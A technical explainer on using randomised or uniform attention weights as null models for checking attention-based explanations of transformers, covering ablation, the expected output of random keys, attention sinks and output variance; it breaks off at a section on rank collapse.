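# Randomised attention as a sanity check on attention-based explanations of transformers

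## Attention, its explanations and the places where randomness can enter

A transformer is a neural network that handles text, images or other data as a sequence of tokens, which are small units such as words, parts of words or patches of a picture. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Attention is the operation that moves information from one token to another. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens in view, then passes on a weighted average of the information those tokens hold. Because the weights are positive and sum to one, they seem to show which tokens the model used, and researchers have based many explanations of model behaviour on them. An easy way to check such an explanation is to replace the learned numbers with random ones and repeat the measurement. Which numbers the researcher replaces determines what the check can show.

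### One attention head, step by step

A transformer keeps one vector for each token. Each layer computes updates from these vectors and adds them back, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A typical layer makes two updates, one from attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, and one from a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

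A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The products are the token's query (what it looks for), its key (what it is matched on) and its value (what it passes on). For one query q and the keys k₁ … k_N of the tokens in view, the head then computes

score: sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

weight: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N))

result: r = a₁v₁ + … + a_N v_N

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle line is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this version of attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), where they wrote it for all queries at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. They divided by √d because they suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes, which slows training.

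Another learned matrix, the output projection W_O, maps the result r back into the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that W_O can be split into one block per head, so that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' individual outputs. This is why it makes sense to speak of one head's contribution.

Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which excludes later tokens before the softmax. The second token of a sentence can therefore attend only to the first token and itself.

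Suppose the tokens are "Mary", "said" and "she", and d is 4, so √d is 2. The numbers below are invented for the query of "she".

| Token | Dot product with the query | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| said | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| she | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (4, 4) |

The head's result for "she" is (7.63, 1.88), close to the value of "Mary". Equal weights of one third would have given (4.67, 4.67), the average of the three values, or value mean. If the value of "Mary" were changed to (0.1, 0), the weight on "Mary" would still be 0.665, but "Mary" would add only about 0.07 to the result.

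This happens in real models too. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches, and that this token's value vector is small. Their attention maps therefore show each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

The same paper stresses that where a head takes information from is completely separable from what it takes. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, while W_V and W_O determine what information is moved. One can run a model, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. One can also run it with made-up attention weights and the learned values, as much of the literature on randomised attention does.

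### Three kinds of explanation

People draw at least three sorts of conclusion from attention, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The most familiar explanation is a claim about token importance, that the model answered as it did because of a particular word, as the high weight on it shows. For such a claim to be faithful, meaning that it reports what the computation depends on, the answer would have to change if the weight went elsewhere. The claim can fail in the small-value case above, and it can also fail in deeper layers. By the tenth layer, the vector at the position of "Mary" holds information that earlier heads brought in from other positions, so a high weight on that position need not mean that the word "Mary" mattered. Elhage and colleagues give a fairly exact account of this for models that have attention but no feed-forward networks. Weights can be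 read at face value when heads act in isolation, but often can't when an earlier head feeds the queries, keys or values of a later one.

Claims about a head's role are more ambitious. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Mary", the head raises the probability of "Smith". Elhage and colleagues tested this interpretation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still found their matches. However, the induction heads relied on a head in the previous layer that attends to the preceding token, and someone who looked only at that earlier head's weights would have misjudged its function.

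Other claims concern attention layers as a class. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, studied 15 models that take both images and text. They concluded that attention mostly rearranges information already present in the residual stream, while feed-forward networks add new directions to it. They distinguish this from the question of which token, head or neuron is responsible for a behaviour. Their evidence concerns the size and geometry of whole updates, and a claim of this kind could be true in a model whose individual weights explained nothing.

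### What can be random, and what stays learned

"Random attention" can mean at least six things.

| What the researcher replaces | What stays learned |
|---|---|
| The attention layer's output | The rest of the network. Nothing of the layer's own computation survives, except a mean or variance that the researcher copies into the noise. |
| The query, key and value vectors | The output projection and the rest of the network. The new vectors carry no information about the input. |
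| The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V | The output projection and the rest of the network. Queries, keys and values still vary with the input, through random matrices. |
| The scores | The values, the output projection and the rest of the network. The softmax and the mask still apply. |
| The order of the weights | Everything that survives random scores, plus the sizes of the weights. A head that put 0.9 on one token still does, but usually on a different token. |
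| The whole network | Only the architecture, or the architecture and the token embeddings if the researcher spares those. |

Random vectors and random matrices are easy to confuse because both go by names like "random QKV". Xi and colleagues use both. Their experiment replaces the weight matrices, while a theorem in their appendix concerns random queries, keys and values. A random matrix preserves some of the similarity between tokens, because two tokens with identical vectors in the residual stream get identical keys from any random W_K. Drawing keys separately for each token preserves none of that similarity, so the same two tokens would get different keys.

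The effect of noise also depends on whether it enters before or after the softmax. If noise replaces the scores, the softmax still produces positive weights that sum to one, so the head still outputs a weighted average of the values. Raw Gaussian noise in place of the weights can be negative and generally doesn't sum to one, so the output can be far from anything the head would normally produce.

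Whole-network randomisation has been used the longest as a check on explanations. It is the basis of the parameter randomisation test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input a model supposedly relied on.

Uniform weights belong with this list even though they are not random. The researcher gives each of the N visible tokens a weight of 1/N, so the head outputs the mean of their values. This is also the expected output when the keys are i.i.d. (drawn independently from one distribution) and independent of the values, so uniform weights are a noise-free counterpart to random keys. If uniform weights do as well as the learned ones on a task, the head's choice of tokens was not needed for that task, though its values may have been.

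### The logic of a null model

A null model is a version of the system that lacks the claimed property. The researcher applies the same measurement to the original system and the null model. If the results are about the same, the original measurement is no evidence for the property, because it gives that result whether or not the property is present.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment of 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found with the standard analysis of the time that parts of its brain predicted the emotions on display. The fish was the null model. The paper proposes the same discipline for neural networks: run the whole analysis on B randomised networks, record the statistic T each time, and compute

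p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high as in the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's example uses BERT, a transformer for text. At each layer, the researchers averaged the token vectors of a sentence and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights, and the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. When the probes classified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers of the trained network did better than the random networks.

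The other layers still hold some grammatical information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers, so random guessing is a poor baseline for measuring what training added.

A claim can also pass a comparison with randomness. Elhage and colleagues tested whether heads in a one-layer model copy tokens, so that attending to a word makes that word more likely to come next. They looked at the eigenvalues of the matrix that leads from an attended token to the output. Copying requires positive eigenvalues, while random matrices should have about as many negative as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying. Chance would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but they did not treat it as proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

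The right null depends on the claim being tested. *Dead Salmons* also probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of named places. Its null randomised the transformer blocks but kept the learned embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and about 38% could still be decoded after the last random block. The final trained layers clearly exceeded that. Randomising the embeddings too would have made the null easier to beat and less informative about the blocks. Similarly, if the claim is that an attention head picks out the right tokens, the null should keep the values and disturb only the attention weights. Replacing the entire layer with noise also removes the values, so any difference could come from their loss.

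### Ablation

Most tests of a head's role use ablation, which means switching the head off and seeing what gets worse.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. The output has to be zeroed before the output projection mixes the heads, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists this placement among the choices researchers rarely audit.

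Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps the head's constant contribution and removes only the part that varies with the input, a decomposition that *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes out. The average is over inputs, unlike the value mean, which is over the tokens of one input.

Resampling ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on another, randomly chosen input. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) did this by shifting the stored activations along a batch of 25 inputs. The replacement is random but realistic, since the head did produce it.

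How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters seems to vary. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the five heads most important for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the benchmark result by 40.6 with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference within the noise. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, researchers using mean ablation could not distinguish supposed "reasoning heads" from a matched set of five other heads, because ablating either set lowered a mathematics result from about 60 to about 50. They then switched to zero ablation, claiming only that it shows what happens under complete removal. That caution is needed because zeroing also removes each head's constant contribution, which may explain a gap that appears only under zeroing.

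Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why ablation can exaggerate a component's importance. Replacing a component's output deletes information, but it can also disrupt later layers by giving them a signal that fits some other input, or no input at all, which they call spoofing. To estimate how much of the damage comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from another input-independent replacement must be spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on a task where the goal is to work out which of two people received an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling.

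Random replacements carry the same risk, probably a larger one when the noise is unlike anything in the network's training. A drop in performance after randomising attention is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Unchanged performance is easier to interpret, since the model still worked despite the disturbance, and it counts against the claim that the task needed what the researcher removed. But it doesn't show that the intact model didn't use it, because networks often contain several routes to the same answer, and when one fails another can take over.

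## Why random keys give the mean of the values

Random keys carry no information about the tokens they belong to, so over many draws each of the N tokens receives an average weight of 1/N. The head's expected output is therefore the mean of the values. This result depends on conditions that several common ways of randomising attention break.

### The proof

A query q can attend to N tokens. We draw their keys k₁ … k_N i.i.d. and independently of q, and write E[x] for the expected value of x, its average over all possible draws.

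The weights are then exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Swapping k₁ and k₂ swaps a₁ and a₂ and leaves the other weights unchanged, because the sum in the softmax denominator does not depend on the order of its terms. The swapped keys are as likely as the original ones, so a₁ and a₂ have the same distribution and therefore the same expected value. The same is true of any other pair of weights.

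The weights also sum to one in every draw, so their expected values sum to one. N equal numbers that sum to one are each 1/N:

E[a₁] = … = E[a_N] = 1/N

If the weights are independent of the values, knowing the values does not change the expected weights, and

E[r | v₁ … v_N] = E[a₁]v₁ + … + E[a_N]v_N = (v₁ + … + v_N) / N

which is the value mean.

Suppose there are two tokens, and each has a score of either 0 or ln 3 (about 1.1) with equal probability. Half the time the scores are equal and both weights are 0.5. A quarter of the time the first token has the higher score and gets 0.75, and a quarter of the time it has the lower score and gets 0.25. The first token's average weight is therefore 0.5, even though half of the draws give the two tokens unequal weights.

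The result for the mean requires only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence. The weights can't be independent, since a weight of 0.9 on one token leaves only 0.1 for all the others. The scores aren't independent either if the query is random, because an unusually long query vector makes all of them larger in magnitude. *LEDiT* (2025), a paper on diffusion transformers, assumes i.i.d. scores in a related proof about the variance of the output.

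In a layer without a mask, every query attends to the same tokens, so every position gets the same expected output. Earlier work had shown that when many such layers are stacked without residual connections, the token vectors become identical. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues proved that residual connections only delay this, so the correlation between tokens still approaches 1 as depth grows unless the network scales down each layer's update.

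### The Gaussian form is not needed

The proof does not depend on the shape of the keys' distribution. The keys could be coin flips or follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The attention weights would still have expected values, because they lie between 0 and 1. If the keys have a non-zero mean, it adds the same amount to every score of a given query, and the softmax cancels it.

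Results about the spread of the output need stronger assumptions. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) starts from Gaussian weight matrices and notes that its variance calculation also works for other i.i.d. entries with zero mean and finite variance. The proof above doesn't require the keys to have zero mean or finite variance.

The same argument applies when a researcher draws i.i.d. scores directly, without using keys, and keeps the learned values. The expected output is then the mean of the learned values. The argument doesn't apply when noise replaces the weights after the softmax. If that noise has mean zero and is independent of the values, the expected output is zero.

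### Theorem F.3

Xi and colleagues state the result as Theorem F.3, which compares two ways of randomising an attention head.

In the "random QKV" scenario, Gaussian noise replaces the queries, keys and values, matching the mean and variance of each. The proof is the same as above, with one more step. The values are now random too, so the average of N of them has expected value μ_V, the mean of the original values. The expected output is therefore μ_V.

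In the "random Δ" scenario, Gaussian noise directly replaces the head's output, and its mean is set to that of the trained output, μ_Y. The theorem's conclusion that both replacements have the same expected output is therefore true only if μ_Y equals μ_V.

| Assumption | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| The random keys are i.i.d. and independent of the query. | All expected weights are equal. |
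| The weights come from a softmax and sum to one. | Each expected weight is 1/N. |
| The weights are independent of the random values. | The expected output, given the values, is their average. |
| The random values are i.i.d. with the original mean μ_V. | The expected output is μ_V. |
| The trained output has mean μ_Y = μ_V. | Both kinds of noise have the same mean. |

Unlike the others, the last assumption concerns the trained head. Xi and colleagues support it by noting that attention outputs a weighted average of the values. They add that the assumption holds if the model's weights are centred on zero, so that queries and keys introduce no bias, or more generally by symmetry. But the symmetry argument applies to random keys, which a trained head doesn't have. A weighted average can also differ from the plain average, as the "Mary said she" example showed.

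### Under a causal mask, the mean is a running average

Under a causal mask, the i-th token attends to i tokens, so N in the proof becomes i. For "Mary said she", the expected outputs at the three positions are (10, 0), (5, 5) and (4.67, 4.67). The output at "Mary" is fixed, because a single visible token always gets a weight of 1.

With a causal mask, uniform attention gives earlier tokens more weight when a researcher averages the attention map over queries. In a text of 64 tokens, the first token's average weight is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64) / 64, or about 0.074. Without a mask it would be 1/64, or about 0.016.

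Depth makes the tilt stronger. After two layers of such averaging with no residual connections, the last of three tokens draws 11/18 of its content from the first token, 5/18 from the second and 2/18 from itself. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general formula and adds residual connections, which let the last token's own vector pass straight through. The resulting curve is U-shaped, with the most influence at the two ends of the text. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the measured influence of each position had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted curve. A claim that training taught a model to rely on the beginning and end of its context should therefore use this curve as its null instead of a flat line, because an untrained model already departs from a flat line.

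### Random matrices do not give i.i.d. keys

Theorem F.3 assumes that a separate random key is drawn for each token. If W_K is random instead, similar tokens get similar keys, which can make the expected attention weights unequal.

Take three tokens A, A and B, where the vectors of A and B are orthogonal and equally long. Fix the query, and draw a Gaussian W_K scaled so that every score has mean 0 and variance 1. Both copies of A get the same score s_A. B gets a score s_B, which is independent of s_A because the vectors are orthogonal. The weight on B is

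a_B = exp(s_B) / (2 exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + 2 exp(s_A − s_B))

The difference s_A − s_B is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Averaging a_B over that distribution gives about 0.38, compared with 0.33 under i.i.d. keys, and each copy of A gets about 0.31.

When the scores are very large, almost all the weight goes to the highest one, and s_A and s_B are equally likely to be the highest. B therefore gets 1/2 of the weight on average, and the two copies of A share the other half. When the scores are close to zero, all three tokens get about 1/3. Scores with unit variance fall between these extremes, so B's average weight is between 1/3 and 1/2.

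All three scores in this example have the same mean and variance, so equal average scores don't guarantee equal average weights. Chowdhury infers uniform weights from the observation that scores in an untrained network average about zero. On real text, uniform weights are therefore an approximation, though apparently a good one.

For a fixed query and a Gaussian W_K, the scores are exchangeable only if all the token vectors have the same length and every pair has the same dot product. Real inputs rarely meet this condition, because texts repeat words and a photograph may contain dozens of nearly identical patches of sky. Tokens in such clusters tend to get less than an equal share of the weight, and unusual tokens tend to get more.

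Noci and colleagues also work with random matrices, and they assume uniform weights because the expected value of a softmax is hard to calculate. They prove the assumption holds in the limit as the key length d grows. Under their initialisation, the scores of a given input shrink towards zero as d grows, so the weights become uniform in every draw, regardless of the similarity between tokens. In their simulations, the theory was still a close approximation with d around 512.

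Random matrices differ from random vectors in two further ways. First, if W_V is also random, with zero mean and independent of the other matrices, the expected output is zero whatever the attention weights are. The mean of the values also has expected value zero, so the theorem's conclusion holds trivially and we learn nothing about attention from it. Second, the expectation is over draws of the matrices. A researcher who draws one set of matrices and applies it to a thousand texts has made only one draw, which may favour the same words in all of them.

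### Keys and values from the same token

The last step of the proof needs weights that are independent of the values. This holds in Theorem F.3, where keys and values are drawn separately. It also holds when W_K is random and the input and W_V are fixed.

The condition can fail when the tokens are random. If a researcher feeds i.i.d. random tokens to a trained head and holds the query fixed, the keys are i.i.d., so every expected weight is 1/N, but each key and its value come from the same token.

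Return to the two tokens with scores of 0 or ln 3, and suppose that a high-scoring token has value 10 and a low-scoring one has value 0. The mean value is 5. Two high-scoring tokens give an output of 10, two low-scoring ones give 0, and a mixed pair, which comes up half the time, gives 7.5. The expected output is 6.25. In general,

E[r] = μ_V + N · Cov(a₁, v₁)

where the covariance is positive if tokens with high weights tend to have high values. Nothing in training keeps this term at zero in a learned head.

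### Positional encodings

Most transformers use a positional encoding to represent token order. Whether it breaks the symmetry depends on where it enters the calculation.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer. Random keys drawn separately for each token don't depend on this vector, so they remain i.i.d. Keys computed with a random W_K keep some position information, because two copies of a word at different positions have different input vectors.

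ALiBi, another positional encoding, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the tokens, and replacing the keys doesn't remove it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) derives the weights for a text that repeats a single token. They are exactly uniform without positional encoding but fall with distance under ALiBi. In a layer with eight heads, the steepest penalty is 0.5 per token, which gives three identical tokens weights of about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, from farthest to nearest. Random i.i.d. keys would add noise to the scores, but nearer tokens would still have higher expected weights.

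Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that independent standard Gaussian queries and keys have an expected score of zero at every distance. Equal expected scores don't guarantee equal expected weights, as the case of A, A and B shows. But Chowdhury points out that rotating a Gaussian vector with zero mean and equal spread in all directions leaves its distribution unchanged, so the rotated keys are still i.i.d. and the expected weights are exactly uniform.

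The shape of the distribution can matter when a model uses rotary encoding. Theorem F.3 gives the random keys the same mean as the trained ones. If that mean isn't zero and the noise enters before the rotation, keys at different positions have different means, so they are no longer identically distributed. The fastest-rotating pair of coordinates turns by one radian per token, so in that pair a mean that lines up with the query at one distance points almost the opposite way three tokens further on. *LLM Biases* (2026) describes a similar effect for learned queries and keys, where identical tokens at different positions can get different scores and distance alone doesn't determine which is higher.

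### Attention sinks and the trained mean

Measurements on trained models contradict the theorem's remaining assumption, that μ_Y equals μ_V. The main reason is the attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning.

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, measured attention in GPT-2 for queries from the ninth token onward. The first token received an average weight of 0.403, while the next three averaged 0.003. Uniform weights would give the first token at most 1/9, or 0.11. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, report a higher figure, 0.563, but they averaged over only eight of the twelve layers, leaving out those where sinks are known to be weaker.

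Ran-Milo and colleagues also traced where this sink comes from. Zeroing the first token's word embedding barely changed the figure, to 0.561, but replacing its position vector with the second token's reduced it to 0.017. GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query, and setting this to zero reduced the figure to 0.251. This is a counterexample to the idea that queries and keys introduce no bias. Models without a query bias also have sinks, so this mechanism isn't universal.

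It is more plausible to assume that weights are centred on zero in an untrained network. Gu and colleagues trained a language model with about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and attention sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. They count a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight exceeds 0.3, about four times the 0.074 that uniform attention gives in a 64-token text. By this measure, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL had a sink on natural text and 70% on random tokens, so sinks can form without meaningful content.

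A large weight on a sink token can change the mean, because sink tokens tend to have small values rather than typical ones. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times the median length in the same head, across five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. Gu and colleagues also found small first-token values in GPT2-Large.

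Researchers disagree somewhat about what the sink's value contributes to a head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value to zero in heads that gave it more than 0.75 of their attention, and concluded that it carries no useful meaning there and mainly absorbs surplus weight. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value points slightly away from the other values, and interpret this as a small learned subtraction. Under both interpretations, a sink makes the head's output smaller.

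Suppose the last token of a 40-token text puts 0.40 of its attention on the first token and spreads the other 0.60 evenly over the remaining 39 tokens. The first token's value is (0, 0), and the values of the other 39 average (8, 4).

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.60 × (8, 4) | (4.8, 2.4) |
| Value mean | 39/40 × (8, 4) | (7.8, 3.9) |

The value mean is more than 1.6 times as long as the trained output. Sinks don't affect the proof for random keys, but because of them, random keys won't generally reproduce a trained head's average output. Sinks also complicate comparisons with uniform weights, because switching to uniform weights in this example would make the head's output much longer, and that alone could change the model's performance.

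### From the layer to the network

Applying the output projection W_O to the heads' expected outputs and adding the results to the residual stream gives the layer's expected output, because both steps are linear. Later steps include nonlinear operations, so applying them to the expected input usually doesn't give the expected output.

In the common arrangement that Gu and colleagues describe, the model normalises the updated residual stream and then applies the feed-forward network. RMSNorm, a widely used normalisation method, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Suppose a token's vector is (0, 3) and random attention adds (4, 0) or (−4, 0) with equal probability, so the expected update is zero. With the learned factors set to 1, RMSNorm turns the two possible sums into (1.13, 0.85) and (−1.13, 0.85), whose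 average is (0, 0.85). Adding the expected update instead leaves (0, 3), which RMSNorm turns into (0, 1.41).

The feed-forward network can widen the gap. A unit that takes the first coordinate and sets negative numbers to zero outputs 1.13 or 0, an average of 0.57, but with the expected update it outputs 0. In the next layer, the altered vectors change the queries and keys, which pass through another softmax.

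Proofs that follow expectations through many random layers generally leave out these steps. Noci and colleagues omit normalisation and use a linear activation function for that part of their analysis, and Chowdhury's model has no feed-forward networks. Real transformers include these steps, so one run with uniform weights can give a different answer from the average of many runs with random keys, even though the expected output of the first randomised layer is the same.

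## How far one random draw departs from that mean

Over many random draws, the head's output averages to the mean of the values, but researchers often make only one draw. How close that draw lands to the mean depends on how unequal the attention weights are, and so mainly on the variance of the scores. Every draw lands close to the mean if the scores vary little, but a draw can land far from it if they vary a lot, because the head's output then comes mostly from one or two arbitrary tokens.

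### The variance of the output

The sum of the squared weights, a₁² + … + a_N², measures how unequal the weights are. It equals 1/N for uniform weights and 1 when one token has all the weight. The reciprocal of this sum is the effective number of tokens. Let R be the sum's expected value over random draws.

Suppose first that the values are i.i.d. with covariance C and independent of the weights. Multiplying a value by aᵢ multiplies its covariance by aᵢ², and the covariances of independent terms add up. For a given set of weights, the output covariance is therefore (a₁² + … + a_N²)C. The weights sum to one, so the mean output is μ_V whatever they are, and their randomness contributes nothing further. Averaging over the weights gives

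Cov(r) = R · C

Now hold the values fixed, as when a researcher randomises only the keys or scores of a trained head. Exchangeable weights all have the same variance, R/N − 1/N². Every pair of weights also has the same covariance, which must be −1/(N − 1) times that variance because the weights sum to a constant. Substituting both into the covariance of a₁v₁ + … + a_N v_N gives

Cov(r) = (R − 1/N) · S

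where S is the sample covariance of the N values, with N − 1 in the denominator.

With uniform weights, R is 1/N. The first formula then gives C/N, the usual covariance of an average of N independent values, and the second gives zero, since nothing is left to vary. When one token has all the weight, R is 1. The first formula then gives C, and the second gives (1 − 1/N)S, the covariance of a value picked uniformly at random.

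The earlier two-token example, with scores of 0 or ln 3, lies between these extremes. The squared weights sum to 0.5 in half the draws and to 0.625 in the other half, so R is 0.5625. If the values are fixed at 10 and 0, S is 50 and the formula gives a variance of 0.0625 × 50 = 3.125. The output is 5 in half the draws, 7.5 in a quarter and 2.5 in a quarter, which also gives a variance of 3.125.

R is an average, and the sum of squared weights differs from draw to draw. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, showed that because of this variation, the output of a very wide random attention layer has heavier tails than a Gaussian across all draws, even though it is Gaussian for any given set of scores. A standard deviation estimated from a handful of draws can therefore understate how often an extreme output occurs.

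### Gaussian scores

Let the scores be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance s². Then exp(score) has expected value exp(s²/2), and exp(2 × score) has expected value exp(2s²). The sum of squared weights is the sum of exp(2 × score) divided by the square of the softmax denominator. If N is large enough for both sums to stay near their expected values,

R ≈ N exp(2s²) / (N exp(s²/2))² = exp(s²) / N

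With N = 1,000 and s² = 1, R is about 0.0027, equivalent to about 368 effective tokens. The square root of R − 1/N is about 0.041, so if the values are held fixed, the output typically departs from their mean by about 4% of their standard deviation.

The departure is small compared with a single value, but it can be large compared with the mean. The mean of a thousand independent values centred on zero is typically about 3% of their standard deviation, so the random departure makes up more of the output than the mean does. If the values share a sizeable common component, the departure hardly matters.

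The approximation for R fails well before attention concentrates on one token. The expected numerator comes mainly from tokens whose scores are about 2s standard deviations above average, but the highest of N Gaussian scores is near √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average, or about 3.7 for 1,000 tokens. Once s exceeds half of that, about 1.86, the expected numerator depends mainly on scores too high to appear in most draws. At s = 1.86, the formula gives 32 effective tokens, while the correct number is nearer 50. At s = 2.63 it gives R = 1, and for any larger s it gives an impossible value.

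### The random energy model

The behaviour as s approaches 3.7 is known from physics. In 1980 Derrida introduced the random energy model, a simple model of a disordered material. Each of its many states has an independent Gaussian energy, and the system occupies a state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). These probabilities are a softmax over Gaussian scores, with tokens as the states. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) uses this correspondence to analyse attention in untrained transformers.

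The transition occurs because higher scores are rarer but contribute more to the softmax denominator. The number of tokens with scores near x standard deviations above average falls roughly as N exp(−x²/2), while each contributes exp(sx). The product is largest at x = s, where there are about N exp(−s²/2) tokens. For 1,000 tokens, this count is about 600 at s = 1, so many tokens share the weight. It falls to about 11 at s = 3 and to 1 at s = √(2 ln N). Beyond that point, a typical draw has no scores near x = s, and the few highest-scoring tokens receive most of the weight. Physicists call this freezing or condensation.

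Giorlandino and Goldt find that, in the limit of infinitely many tokens, R is zero below the transition and 1 − √(2 ln N)/s above it. They also find that, ignoring the scale of the value matrix, the output's average squared length is p + (q − p)R, where q is the average squared length of the token vectors and p is the average dot product between two of them, both divided by the dimension. This agrees with the first variance formula because R multiplies only the part that differs between tokens.

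The transition occurs at a larger s when tokens are similar. When W_K is random, whatever the tokens have in common shifts all of a query's scores equally and cancels out in the softmax. If the average cosine similarity between tokens is 0.5, half of the score variance comes from this shared shift, and the transition for 1,000 tokens moves from s = 3.7 to about 5.3.

The transition is sharp only in the infinite limit. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) measured it at realistic sizes in a Hopfield network, a model of associative memory. In this version, the network's update is a single softmax attention step. The keys were noisy copies of hidden original patterns, and the query was a new noisy copy. The query's scores against the M copies of the same original behave like independent Gaussians with equal spread, as the random energy model requires. The simulations matched the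 model with no fitted parameters.

| Copies M | Freezing point √(2 ln M) | Effective fraction there | Effective number there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 2.9 | 0.07 | 4.5 |
| 256 | 3.3 | 0.02 | about 5 |

The number of copies that share the weight starts to fall at a standard deviation of about 1, well below the freezing point. Several copies still share the weight at the freezing point, and about two do at twice that standard deviation.

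Real scores can depart from the Gaussian pattern. When Alemanno used images as keys, with 256 per class, handwritten digits followed the prediction closely but pictures of clothing did not. At a standard deviation of 4.4, about 28 clothing images still shared the weight, compared with the three or four that the random energy model predicts. Many of those images were almost equally close to the query, so no single image could take most of the weight.

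A stack of layers can also condense earlier than one layer would. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, simulated tokens that repeatedly attend to each other by plain similarity and then move part of the way towards the result. Condensation with frozen Gaussian scores needs an s that grows with √(ln N), but in this simulation a fixed sharpness was enough regardless of the number of tokens, because tokens that attend to each other become more alike and so attend to each other more. Their model has no query, key or value matrices, so it is unclear how strong this feedback is in a network that uses a new random matrix in every layer.

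### Two meanings of "random attention"

The label "random attention" can therefore describe very different interventions. These are the effective numbers for 1,000 tokens with independent Gaussian scores:

| Standard deviation of the scores | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 992 |
| 1 | about 368 |
| 1.86 | about 50 |
| 3.7 | a handful |
| 7.4 | about 2 |

The first row corresponds to the initialisation used for GPT models, for which *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* calculates a score variance of 0.0079. A freshly initialised network of this kind has nearly uniform attention in every draw. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate that a standard BERT initialisation is also far below the transition.

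Noise matched to the statistics of a trained head can be much stronger. If the coordinates of the queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the scores have standard deviation s = σ². With σ = 1, s is 1 and several hundred tokens contribute to the average. Doubling the length of both vectors (σ = 2) raises s to 4, which is past the transition for 1,000 tokens, so the head comes close to picking one token at random.

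The two regimes also disturb a model differently. In the first, a randomised head behaves nearly like one with uniform weights, so the result can be interpreted like that of a uniform-weights test. In the second, the head outputs the content of a few wrong tokens, and its output vector can be much longer. For 1,000 value vectors centred on zero, a single vector is typically about 32 times as long as their mean. A drop in performance may then come from an unusually large and misleading signal, as in the spoofing that Li and Janson described. Researchers who randomise attention should report the effective number of tokens, because readers can't tell from the word "random" which regime was tested.

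### The spectral gap and rank collapse

The calculation so far covers only one query. The weights of all N queries form an N × N matrix A, and multiplying the values by A gives all N outputs. The singular values of A are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the values along different directions, where each direction is a pattern across the tokens.

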